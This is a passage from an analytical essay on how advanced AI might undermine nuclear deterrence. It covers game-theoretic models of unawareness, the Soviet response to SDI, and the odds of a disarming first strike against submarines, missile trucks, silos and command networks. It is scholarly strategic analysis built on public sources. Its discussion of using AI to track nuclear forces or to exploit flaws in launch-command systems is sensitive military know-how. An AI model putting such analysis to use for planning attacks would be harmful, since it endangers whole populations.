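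Protecting AI projects can also frighten a rival. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* warns that Chinese leaders might read American hardening as preparation for a technological monopoly. Mueller answers this kind of worry by arguing that most measures for protecting AI give their owner little offensive military power. That is true of a backup generator or a thicker wall, but the AI project they protect could go on to invent a way to disarm the other side, whereas a protected missile submarine is useful mainly for retaliation. Chinese leaders might therefore see an American data centre that nobody could sabotage as a source of new weapons.

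Protecting the rest of society is less threatening, though it also slightly reduces stability. If emergency preparations cut an attacker's loss in a retaliatory strike from 99 times its gain to 49 times, it would attack when the chance of retaliation was below 2 percent, rather than below 1 percent. Better cybersecurity and disaster plans would do little to reduce the damage from a nuclear weapon on a city, so a rival should not worry much about them. A nationwide programme of fallout shelters would give it more reason to worry.

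### Preparing for threats that nobody has listed

Some preparations work whatever causes the damage, so they can help even against a weapon that nobody has imagined and nobody can specifically defend against. A hospital with its own generator can survive a blackout without knowing whether a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI caused it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes this case for accidents. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, because failures combine in ways that nobody can foresee. Jackson expects some AI accidents to be inevitable too, and he draws on civil defence and the American preparations for terrorism after 2001.

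He adds that resilience could help a country compete. Suppose one country gains 100 units of benefit a year from advanced AI but loses 60 to accidents and misuse, while another gains 80 and loses 20. The second country's net gain is 20 units a year larger, even if it adopted the technology later.

Resilience is harder to achieve against an enemy than against accidents, however, because a superintelligent attacker would look for shared points of failure, such as a fuel depot that supplies every hospital's generator. Nuclear arsenals can have the same problem. Their owners can spread weapons among submarines, trucks and silos without knowing what will threaten them, which makes it less likely that one invention will endanger them all. But this does not protect against a weakness that all the weapons share, such as a flaw in the systems that carry launch orders.

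### If progress is sudden

Mazarr accepts that his argument could change if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence and forced a government to face strategic defeat. He says his plan has "shock absorbers" for such moments, but some parts of it would help very little. A promise would mean less to a government that thought its survival was at stake, and with better intelligence it might only learn sooner that it was losing.

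The plan to answer new weapons as they appear depends on having enough time. Suppose a rival takes five years to turn a discovery into a working force, and the threatened country notices after one year and then needs three years to respond. Its response is ready a year before the rival's force. If automated research and factories cut the rival's five years to one, the country is exposed for three years. Even if its own AI halves the time it needs to respond, it is still exposed for a year and a half. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* makes a similar objection to AGI Rideout, warning that if AI rapidly improved itself, riding out the transition might only postpone a country's defeat.

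Measures already in place would still help, such as varied nuclear forces, backup communications, and data centres that do not all depend on the same power line. Governments can invest in these without first deciding whether progress will be gradual. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a newer RAND strategy that treats the possibility of a decisive lead as one of five main uncertainties and advises the United States to keep its options open. If serious danger is close, the strategy favours buying time, building defences and investing in resilience. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seatbelts.

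Someone would have to pay for these measures before knowing whether they were necessary. In the United States, private companies would bear much of the cost because they own most of the AI industry. Mueller expects them to resist sacrificing efficiency unless they are convinced of the danger. A company that builds a spare data centre in another state has less money for chips, and its competitors may not build one.

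## Whether capabilities nobody can name restrain leaders or frighten them

Leaders who are considering a nuclear attack have to list the possible outcomes and weigh the value of each by its probability. The result is reliable only if the list is complete, which it isn't if a rival's AI might invent things that nobody has thought of. This could make leaders cautious, because an attack might go wrong in ways they have not foreseen, or frighten them, because the rival might already have a weapon they have not imagined.

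### Why standard models leave out surprise

In *Unawareness*, the economist Burkhard Schipper (2014) distinguishes between having difficulty estimating a possibility's probability and failing to conceive of the possibility at all, which he calls unawareness.

Standard models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness. They start from a set of all possible states of the world and assume that people know whatever is true in every state. You can never know that you are unaware of a particular weapon, so the statement "I don't know that I am unaware of it" is true in every state, and the model implies that you know this statement. But to know it, you would have to think about the weapon, so you could not be unaware of it. The same argument applies to anything else, so nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

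The economist George Shackle had made a similar complaint about game theory in 1972. He wrote that game theorists assumed players knew every possibility, and so eliminated surprise, "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) quotes this passage and tries to show that newer models can do better.

### Players with different lists

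In *Interactive Unawareness* (2005), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper solved the problem by replacing the single set of states with several, some more detailed than others. Each player reasons only about the possibilities in his own set. In one of Schipper's examples, a firm's shares are worth $100 each. Only the owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cut each share's value by $20, and only the buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. Each knows that the other has overlooked something but doesn't suspect that he has too.

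Two governments could each be unaware of the other's new capability. One might have a new way to find submarines and the other a new kind of decoy, and both might think they were ahead. Neither would be restrained or frightened by a capability it didn't know about, and an attacker would be overconfident because its calculations would leave out the decoy.

A government behaves differently if it suspects that a rival has capabilities it hasn't thought of. *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) describes how a person can know that someone else may be aware of something he has never thought of, even though he cannot know what it is. An intelligence agency would be in this position if it intercepted the code name of a secret weapon without learning what the weapon did.

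*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) models a player's suspicion that an opponent has moves the player can't name. It represents whatever the opponent might do as a "virtual move", along with the player's guess at how things would turn out afterwards. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. They suggest that in a war, a side that suspects the enemy has some unknown new technology may be more willing to make peace.

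But a similar suspicion can make a player bolder. In one of Schipper's games, two partners always receive the same score. One of them can end the game with 4 points each or keep playing. The safest way to keep playing appears to give only 3, so he ends the game. But if he suspects that his partner has a good move he has never thought of, he may give up the certain 4 points to find out.

The two examples differ because the virtual move is assumed to be bad in one and good in the other. Schipper says he has no theory of how players should value such moves. The mathematics can describe a government that worries about unknown weapons, but it can't be used to work out how much the government should worry.

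Schipper also distinguishes learning, which removes possibilities from a player's list, from discovery, which adds them. Spies usually help a government learn, but if they found a completely new kind of weapon, the government would have more possibilities to consider and more reason to suspect that it had missed others. In Schipper's models, a surprised player can use the longer list in the next round, but a government that has lost a nuclear war may not get another chance.

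### How a 5 percent allowance affects each side

Suppose retaliation would cost an attacker 99 times what it could gain, so that an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 percent. The attacker's AI examines every known way the victim could retaliate and puts the total chance at 0.1 percent. The attack now looks worthwhile. But if the attacker's leaders allow a 5 percent chance that the victim has a countermeasure they have not imagined, the chance of retaliation becomes

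1 − (0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 5.1 percent,

and they hold back. Better weapons would not change this, because eliminating the known 0.1 percent would still leave the other 5 percent. The attack is worthwhile only if the allowance for unimagined countermeasures falls below about 0.9 percent.

Suppose the other government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has a disarming weapon nobody else has imagined and will use it. The government cannot build a defence against that specific weapon, but it could disperse its forces, let more officers order a launch, or strike first. If being disarmed would be a loss of 100 units, its expected loss from this danger is 5. On the same scale, its expected loss from a first strike with a 90 percent chance of bringing retaliation would be 89. Striking first would be better than waiting only if the chance of retaliation were below 6 percent.

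Dispersing the forces is much more sensible. Delegating launch authority is harder to judge. If delegation removed the danger completely, and an accidental nuclear war also counted as a loss of 100 units, the government should accept up to a 5 percent chance of such a war on the basis of a number that nobody could check.

Together, these reactions could lead to war. By the calculation Ellsberg used for crises, an attacker that expects a 5.1 percent chance of retaliation will still strike if it sees more than a 4.1 percent chance that the other side is about to strike first. When it sees its frightened rival dispersing missiles and giving more officers the power to launch them, it may raise its estimate of a first strike to 5 percent. The 5.1 percent chance of retaliation that deterred it on a calm day would then no longer deter it.

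The two governments may not make the same allowance either. A country with much better AI would probably have a longer list of possible countermeasures, and after its AI had anticipated its rivals correctly for a few years, its leaders might cut their allowance to 0.5 percent. The total chance of retaliation would then be 0.6 percent, and they would attack. So unknown capabilities might do least to restrain the country most able to attack. Its likely victim, the country with worse AI, would have the most reason to fear an unknown weapon.

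### Drexler's argument that nobody can be confident of winning

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no country, not even the leading one, can have well-founded confidence that it will win. Experts disagree about what even today's AI can do. New methods keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power, and automating AI research will make progress both faster and harder to predict.

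Governments also don't know what their rivals know. Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered the operation, called Volt Typhoon, in 2023. Secrecy even prevents analysts from learning everything their own side knows. Drexler adds that new weapons have often performed unexpectedly in war, from tanks and machine guns in the First World War to small drones in recent conflicts. Two armies equipped with AI might use weapons and tactics nobody has thought of yet.

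He concludes that governments should look for arrangements that make both sides safer, such as building weapons that are useful mainly for defence.

Drexler's argument is more convincing about attacking than about racing to build better AI. An attacker needs to be almost certain that a disarming strike would work, so a small doubt can stop it. A government can decide to race with much less certainty. It only has to think that falling behind would be worse than racing, and not knowing what a rival might invent is a good reason to think so.

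The uncertainty might not last either. Drexler accepts that one side could get so far ahead that everyone could see who would win. The other side might then take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. His example is a nuclear explosion high above the sea near the rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including those in data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly injuring anyone. The attacker would gamble that the rival would respond in the same way instead of destroying cities.

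Drexler therefore considers confidence in winning dangerous in itself. The inspections he also recommends might add to that danger by showing both sides who was ahead. He suggests that inspectors could confirm limits on weapons without revealing sensitive details, and that governments could keep the kinds of uncertainty that help stability. Governments would find it hard to know in advance which kinds help.

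### The Calvinball objection

Fearon distrusts arguments about what superintelligence might invent. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, he compares them to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If someone says that an AI could hack the systems that carry nuclear launch orders, the answer is to disconnect those systems from outside networks. Then someone says it could brainwash or blackmail the people who operate the systems, or even the country's leaders. Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

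If people may suppose any ability that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and have no way to protect against them all. Fearon argues that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all research into such abilities everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to develop them would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

The objection also applies to the argument that ignorance restrains attackers. The attacker in the earlier example holds back with an allowance of 5 percent but attacks with one of 0.5 percent. Past experience offers only a little guidance on which figure to use. Schipper cites Simon Grant and John Quiggin's argument that people should infer, from past experience and from what others overlook, that they might be unaware of something too, but this doesn't tell them how likely that is. Military history might suggest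 how often unexpected weapons appear, but a superintelligence could make them appear much more often.

Governments can still compare some policies without knowing how likely an unimagined weapon is. Spreading missiles among submarines, trucks and silos makes a country safer whether the chance is 0.5 percent or 20 percent. At 0.5 percent, however, the added safety may not be worth the price, and delegating launch authority could do more harm than good. Fearon's objection is therefore strongest against policies that accept a large, known danger to avoid one that nobody can describe.

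Fearon's solution is to ask what a superintelligence could not do. He regards the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as a placeholder rather than a definition, and he thinks limits are easier to discuss. Limits are also useful because they can apply to weapons nobody has imagined. For example, no invention would let an attacker predict a private coin toss. But Fearon's limits are loose, so they leave many threats possible.

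It may be more useful to list the ways retaliation could fail, and Wohlstetter's requirements for a second strike come close to such a list. To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to destroy the other side's weapons, stop its leaders from deciding to retaliate, block their order, or keep the weapons from reaching and destroying their targets. A weapon that nobody has imagined would still have to do one of these things. Even brainwashing, which seems like a completely new kind of threat, is a way of stopping leaders from deciding to retaliate.

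A government can use a list like this to decide what to protect, but not to judge how likely each failure is. In Schipper's terms, the list turns unawareness into ordinary uncertainty about probabilities. The government might still attack out of fear, even if the weapon it feared was impossible.

### Soviet reactions to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1980s Soviet leaders faced an American project whose results nobody could predict. President Reagan announced plans for a missile defence in March 1983. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included research on lasers and other beam weapons that might be based in space.

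Soviet leaders condemned the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) immediately, but their planners took little notice at first. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* examines the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, whose notes list about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission for the third quarter of 1983, none of them connected with SDI. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000.

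In July 1985 the Soviet government nevertheless approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on weapons in space. Most of the projects already existed. According to Podvig, the defence industry used the American programme to get more money for them.

Some Soviet officials also feared a use of the technology that most American officials had not considered. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) describes their concern that a laser able to destroy a rising missile could also hit targets on the ground, almost without warning. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was really developing an offensive weapon that could carry out a disarming first strike practically instantly.

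The fear had some technical basis. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn a city in minutes. In 1986 a committee of physicists told the State Department that attacks from space were possible but would be much less effective than nuclear weapons. The committee saw no sign that the Americans intended such attacks.

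Reagan gave Gorbachev a similar answer in Reykjavik that October. The opening of Savranskaya's *Review Essay 124* (2025) describes Reagan's promise not to use SDI offensively as sincere. But Gorbachev had already written that neither side would rely on assurances of good intentions, and that governments judge a weapon by what it can do.

Like the owner and the buyer of the firm, the two governments in effect had different lists of uses for the same technology. The lists partly overlapped, since the physicist Edward Teller had mentioned attacks on ground targets in a 1982 letter to Reagan. Westwick attributes the dispute to a lack of empathy on both sides.

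Fear of SDI made Soviet leaders reluctant to give up missiles, but these accounts give no sign that it brought them close to a first strike. The CIA's declassified *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* reports that Soviet leaders regarded a large offensive arsenal as a critical hedge against a sudden expansion of American defences. They argued that a treaty limiting that arsenal would leave them vulnerable to a first strike.

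Soviet leaders became more confident as their engineers developed countermeasures. By December 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*, two military writers had publicly suggested space mines, coatings to deflect lasers, and more missiles. Two days after the Reykjavik meeting, the Politburo asked for a coordinated plan. The plan the government approved in 1987 included missiles with shorter-burning engines, better decoys, and weapons to attack the defence's satellites. Most of these projects used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig concludes that the plan gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions, even though they never carried out the changes to their missiles.

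Westwick thinks the fear lasted longer. Soviet negotiators agreed in 1987 to discuss medium-range missiles separately from SDI, but they kept linking SDI to talks on long-range weapons until 1989. By then the Americans were turning from beam weapons to small interceptors that could not threaten targets on the ground. Soviet leaders may therefore have relaxed partly because the threat had shrunk.

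On either account, this history supports Fearon's method more than Drexler's hope that uncertainty will encourage cooperation. Uncertainty about SDI made arms control harder and helped the Soviet defence industry get funding. Agreement became easier once Soviet leaders were more confident they could defeat an American shield. They gained that confidence in the way Fearon recommends, by asking what the technology could not do and finding a response to each remaining threat.

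But they could do this only because the Americans had announced what they were trying to build. Velikhov's commission could estimate when a laser weapon might be ready, and engineers could design a missile that would be harder for a laser to destroy. They also had several years to work, during which the United States deployed nothing. Nobody could estimate when an invention that no one had described would be ready, or design a missile to withstand it.

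Western analysts at the time offered one explanation that does involve unknown inventions. The United States had repeatedly produced new weapons, from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile, so Soviet leaders may have expected it to succeed again even when their own scientists were doubtful. The analysts were guessing at Soviet thinking, but if they were right, a country with superintelligence could frighten its rivals simply by having a record of surprising them. Velikhov's doubts did not stop the Soviet defence industry from getting its programmes approved in 1985, and he could not have assessed an invention that nobody could describe.

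## Whether every weapon could be found and destroyed at once

To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to destroy the rival's weapons, stop their crews from receiving a launch order, or intercept whatever the crews fired. It could also combine these methods, so that one made up for another's failures. AI might help with all three, but the strike would have to be almost perfect.

### How reliable the strike would have to be

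Suppose a country keeps 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all of them is about 90 percent. Leaders who could lose 99 times as much from retaliation as they could gain from a successful attack would need the chance of retaliation to be below 1 percent before attacking. That requires about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each weapon.

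| Number of targets | Chance of destroying all at 99% each | Chance of destroying all at 99.9% each | Reliability needed per target for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.999% |

The targets in the table are submarines, trucks and silos rather than warheads. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing just one could ruin the whole attack.

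### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and the newest submarines make very little noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) calculates how long ten American attack submarines would need to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines, under assumptions that favour the hunters. Each missile submarine stays within its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the hunters know the boundaries. Two attack submarines search each area at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm, and meet no opposition.

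Searching each area once takes about 63 days. A submarine may move into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it within t days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63). Stefanick puts the chance of finding all five submarines at 77 percent in 180 days and about 10 percent in 60 days.

By the same formula, the hunters would need about 390 days to have a 99 percent chance of finding all five submarines. If AI let them hear ten times as far, they would still need about 39 days. They would also have to follow each submarine they found until they found the last one, because an attack on the first would warn the others.

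American submarines patrol areas at least ten times larger, so the search would take about ten times as long. Underwater drones could in theory follow the submarines in relays. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call for a replacement up to 10 kilometres away. Covering 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones at sea, with many more in transit or under repair. Automated factories might make that many drones affordable, but a signal loud enough to travel 10 kilometres could also alert the submarine.

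Russia and China keep their submarines closer to home, where they can protect them with aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. The longer a hunter searches these waters, the more likely it is to pass a sensor. If sensors detect hunters at three times the rate that hunters find missile submarines, three out of four hunters will be detected before they find a submarine. AI may help the defenders more than the hunters here, because fixed sensors can collect years of data on the same stretch of sea. Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond."

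Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, also thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies he examined, only AI that analyses underwater sound would improve detection, and he expects the improvement to be gradual. A summary of his research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, says that quantum sensors would not solve the problems that limit detection today, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. Pimpale disagrees about satellites, and expects large fleets of them, carrying radar and lasers, to expose submarines. But he accepts that the exposure would be brief, and that an attacker would need underwater drones to keep track of the submarines.

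Other researchers are less confident that submarines can stay hidden. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable." Graham and Singer describe a Chinese project to build a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space. Submarine crews could respond by diving deeper and moving more slowly, or by releasing decoy drones, according to an article from City St George's, University of London.

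Forecasts for the next few decades are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because it might do decades of research in a year or two. The short range of underwater drones is an engineering problem that such an AI might solve. It could not make seawater transparent to radar or remove the ocean's natural noise, but it might find some trace of a submarine that nobody has thought to look for. Stefanick himself urges the United States to keep studying ocean physics so that it does not miss a new way to track submarines.

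### Missiles on trucks

Russian and Chinese crews can hide their missile trucks under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them at night or beneath clouds. An attacker would have to find every truck deep inside enemy territory within minutes or hours.

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks than submarines. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Engineers could train an AI to recognise the trucks by using photographs of military parades in Beijing. In most public models of an attack on these trucks, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be. A more recent sighting reduces the number of warheads needed because the truck has had less time to move.

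Ten minutes after a satellite sees it, a truck that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures, but the area would still grow much faster than the elapsed time. Doubling the truck's speed also roughly quadruples the area an attacker must cover.

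*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, recalls that the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. The same coalition would now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could process their data much faster.

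The defenders can use cheap decoys. Suppose a country has 100 real missile trucks and 900 fakes, and an AI recognises 99 percent of the real ones. It would miss one on average and have a 37 percent chance of finding all 100. The attacker could tell the AI to count doubtful cases as real, but would then waste warheads on fakes. In a crisis, the defenders could also shoot down satellites and move the trucks while the attacker couldn't see them. Lalwani warns that this contest between hiding and finding could itself cause instability.

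### Missiles in silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so their owners rely on thick concrete, large numbers and the option of launching before the enemy's warheads arrive. Concrete now offers much less protection. According to Lieber and Press, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If each shot is independent, an attacker who wanted a 99 percent chance of destroying one silo would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 but only two in 2017.

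According to one analysis, a plausible attack could eliminate 200 silos. With two warheads per silo, the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent, and two silos survive on average. With four per silo, or 800 warheads, the chance rises to 98 percent. The true chance could be lower, because a mistaken estimate of the silos' strength would affect all 800 warheads.

War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* reports that in simulations of a Russian attack on 400 American silos, 100 to 200 missiles survived even under the most pessimistic assumptions.

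The option of launching early also protects silos, because the attacker might hit empty ones. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* adds that it keeps the attacker from getting by with fewer warheads. If the missiles were certain to stay in their silos, the attacker could fire one warhead at each silo, use satellites to see which had survived, and fire again only at those. With 200 silos and a 90 percent chance that each warhead destroys its target, this would take about 220 warheads, instead of the 400 needed to fire two at every silo, and would also leave two silos intact on average.

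AI could speed up such damage checks or interfere with the systems that warn of an attack. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack these systems outright, but he notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown how well AI can find software flaws, and an attacker might use such flaws to confuse or delay a warning. Missiles fired from nearby submarines on low trajectories could also cut the warning time to about ten minutes. A country that responded by preparing to launch faster would be more likely to react to a false alarm.

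### The systems that carry launch orders

A country cannot retaliate with its surviving weapons if nobody can decide to fire them or give the order. US nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, and command posts on the ground and in aircraft. AI might help an attacker find the mobile command posts. It would help little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit.

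Hacking is much harder to assess. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) explains that as armed forces put more digital technology into NC3, their rivals have more reason to break in, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable weapons in war. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3. But these networks are probably among the best protected in the world, with backups that run on different software and frequencies. AI can also help their owners find and repair flaws. An intruder would have to stay inside undetected for a long time. If the owners discovered the intrusion, they might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

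Even a successful attack on NC3 might not prevent retaliation. If the commander of a British submarine concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he or she opens a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. A cyberattack might therefore only delay retaliation, but that could give the attacker time to find the remaining submarines and trucks.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

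An attacker could also try to intercept the missiles that survived its first strike. The American Golden Dome project shows that a reliable shield is still far away. In May 2026, the Associated Press reported that the Congressional Budget Office had estimated the project's cost at $1.2 trillion, compared with the $175 billion President Trump had announced (Hussein, 2026). The office had to base its estimate on an illustrative design rather than a specific government proposal.

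That design centres on about 7,800 interceptors in orbit, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* puts their cost at $743 billion over 20 years. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, so the government would have to buy about 31,000 over the 20 years.

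The government disputes the $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome and most recently put the cost at about $185 billion. The general in charge told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of older systems and "multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

The CBO told Washington Technology that even the $1.2 trillion system "would not be impenetrable", particularly against a large attack by Russia or China (*Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*, 2026). The Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to develop orbital interceptors and expects to begin adding them to the system in 2028. But MeriTalk reported in May that the interceptors did not yet exist and might not be part of the final design.

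AI could help such a shield predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, and use lighter interceptors. But to recognize decoys, it would need reliable data about the enemy's. Winter-Levy points out that a rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt that data. The rival could also save its best decoys for a war, so the AI would first see them during an attack.

A missile shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop one weakened by a first strike. Suppose a first strike destroys each of 100 single-missile launchers with a probability of 95 percent. The chance that none survives is less than 1 percent. But if the shield stops 90 percent of the surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises to about 61 percent. The attacker would still be taking a 39 percent risk of losing at least one city, which few leaders would accept outside a crisis. Even so,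 a rival would have good reason to object to the shield.

### Flaws that many weapons share

All these calculations assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', but one discovery could endanger many weapons at once. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an attacker's AI has found a flaw shared by all 100 of a rival's weapons, such as one that lets the attacker block every launch order permanently. If it has not found one, the attacker has the usual 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon. Overall, the chance of preventing all retaliation rises from 37 percent to 68 percent. If the AI were certain to have found such a flaw, the reliability of the attacker's other weapons and sensors would hardly matter.

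The attacker's plan could have a shared flaw too. It might depend on a single AI system that every decoy fools in the same way. If the plan has a 5 percent chance of failing because of such a flaw, and otherwise destroys each of 100 weapons with 99.99 percent reliability, its chance of success is about 94 percent. More accurate warheads could not raise that above 95 percent.

A shared flaw is the most important unknown unknown for a disarming strike. It could make a seemingly hopeless attack succeed or a seemingly certain one fail, and testing weapons one at a time might not reveal it. The owner of an arsenal can look for such flaws more easily than an attacker, because its engineers can examine every radio and line of code, while the attacker has to learn about them from outside. Lalwani recommends that governments review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.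 But a country with much better AI might find a flaw the review missed.

### Whether the problem is too hard to compute

According to Fearon, Edward Geist of RAND argues in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, that AI could never provide the information needed for a disarming strike. An attacker would have to combine data from many sensors into one picture of where every weapon is, a task called sensor fusion. Geist thinks results in theoretical computer science show that this would require an impossibly large amount of computing when information is incomplete and the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors.

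Identical trucks become harder to track with each satellite pass. Suppose a satellite photographs ten of them on one pass and ten on the next. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the first image with those in the second. After five passes, there are more than 10^26 possible histories, even without decoys, missed sightings or false alarms.

A computer can find the best match between two images without checking every possibility. For three or more images, the general problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Faster computers help little with such problems. If each extra truck doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more trucks.

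In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon look for such limits in the laws of physics and in computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. A superintelligence might discover a better method for solving a problem than people have, but it cannot find a fast one if none exists.

According to Fearon, Geist claims that we can be certain AI will not solve the sensor-fusion problems of a disarming strike. Worst-case hardness means that some cases would take too long to solve, but an attacker may not face one of those cases, so hardness alone does not justify that certainty. Planning the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet companies plan good routes every day. An attacker could also make its problem easier by having satellites pass every minute instead of every hour, which would leave much less doubt about which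 truck is which. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument but is not sure he would go that far.

Practical success is harder in war than in delivery planning because the other side can arrange its decoys to confuse the computer and because a nearly correct answer may be useless. In a reply to a different argument about the limits of AI, Rapaport (2023) points out that perfection may not be necessary. That is true of most tasks, including delivery planning, where a route that is 1 percent too long wastes only a little fuel. But an attacker that misses one missile truck in 100 may lose a city.

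Missing information is harder for an attacker to overcome than a lack of computing power. If the data are equally consistent with a missile truck being in either of two tunnels, no computer can work out which one it is in. Stefanick notes that submarine-tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power if there are too many false alarms. An attacker could still bomb both tunnels or add more sensors, so missing information makes a successful attack harder and less certain, but not impossible. Defenders can use AI too, and Lalwani cites Geist's suggestion that it could improve deception enough to offset better detection.

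### A strike that nobody can rehearse

An attacker would also need to know that its plan was reliable enough. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 times, engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. To show in the same way that a whole disarming strike would fail less than 1 percent of the time, the attacker would need about 300 successful rehearsals under realistic conditions, and it could not hold even one.

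Some parts of the plan are easier to test than others. A navy that tracks a rival's submarines in peacetime can check some of its AI's predictions when the submarines return to port. But in a crisis, the rival may send more submarines to sea or use decoys it has never shown. Testing malware on the real launch network could look like the start of an attack. Winter-Levy says that an attacker would have to use a model of the network instead, and that the model's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about the network, which is a closely guarded secret.

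A superintelligent AI could run millions of simulations of a disarming strike, but they might all contain the same mistake, so running more could not assure a president that the plan would work. A long record of success at other tasks would also be weak evidence about a war in which the other side was hiding its best countermeasures. Winter-Levy adds that a disarming strike might involve launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, which makes it an enormous gamble for any leader.

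An attacker that has never rehearsed its strike may doubt that it would work, but this doubt protects a country less if the country's leaders fear an attack more than they trust the doubt to prevent one. The leaders do not know how confident the other side is, and they may assume that its AI has solved problems that their own experts consider impossible.

### Whether destroying 90 percent would matter

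A country might settle for destroying most of its rival's weapons. Strategists have long disagreed about whether this kind of damage limitation would be worth much if the surviving weapons could still devastate several cities.

Whether striking first makes sense depends partly on how likely war already seems. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if the other side struck first, and would certainly face retaliation if it struck first itself. If retaliation would do 99 units of damage, striking first is better only when the other side is more than 99 percent likely to attack. If destroying 90 percent of the other side's weapons cut the damage from retaliation to 50 units, the threshold would be 50 percent. If missile defence cut it further, to 10 units, the threshold would be 10 percent. None of these attacks makes sense on a calm day, but the last one might in a severe crisis,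 even though the attacker would expect to lose some of its cities.

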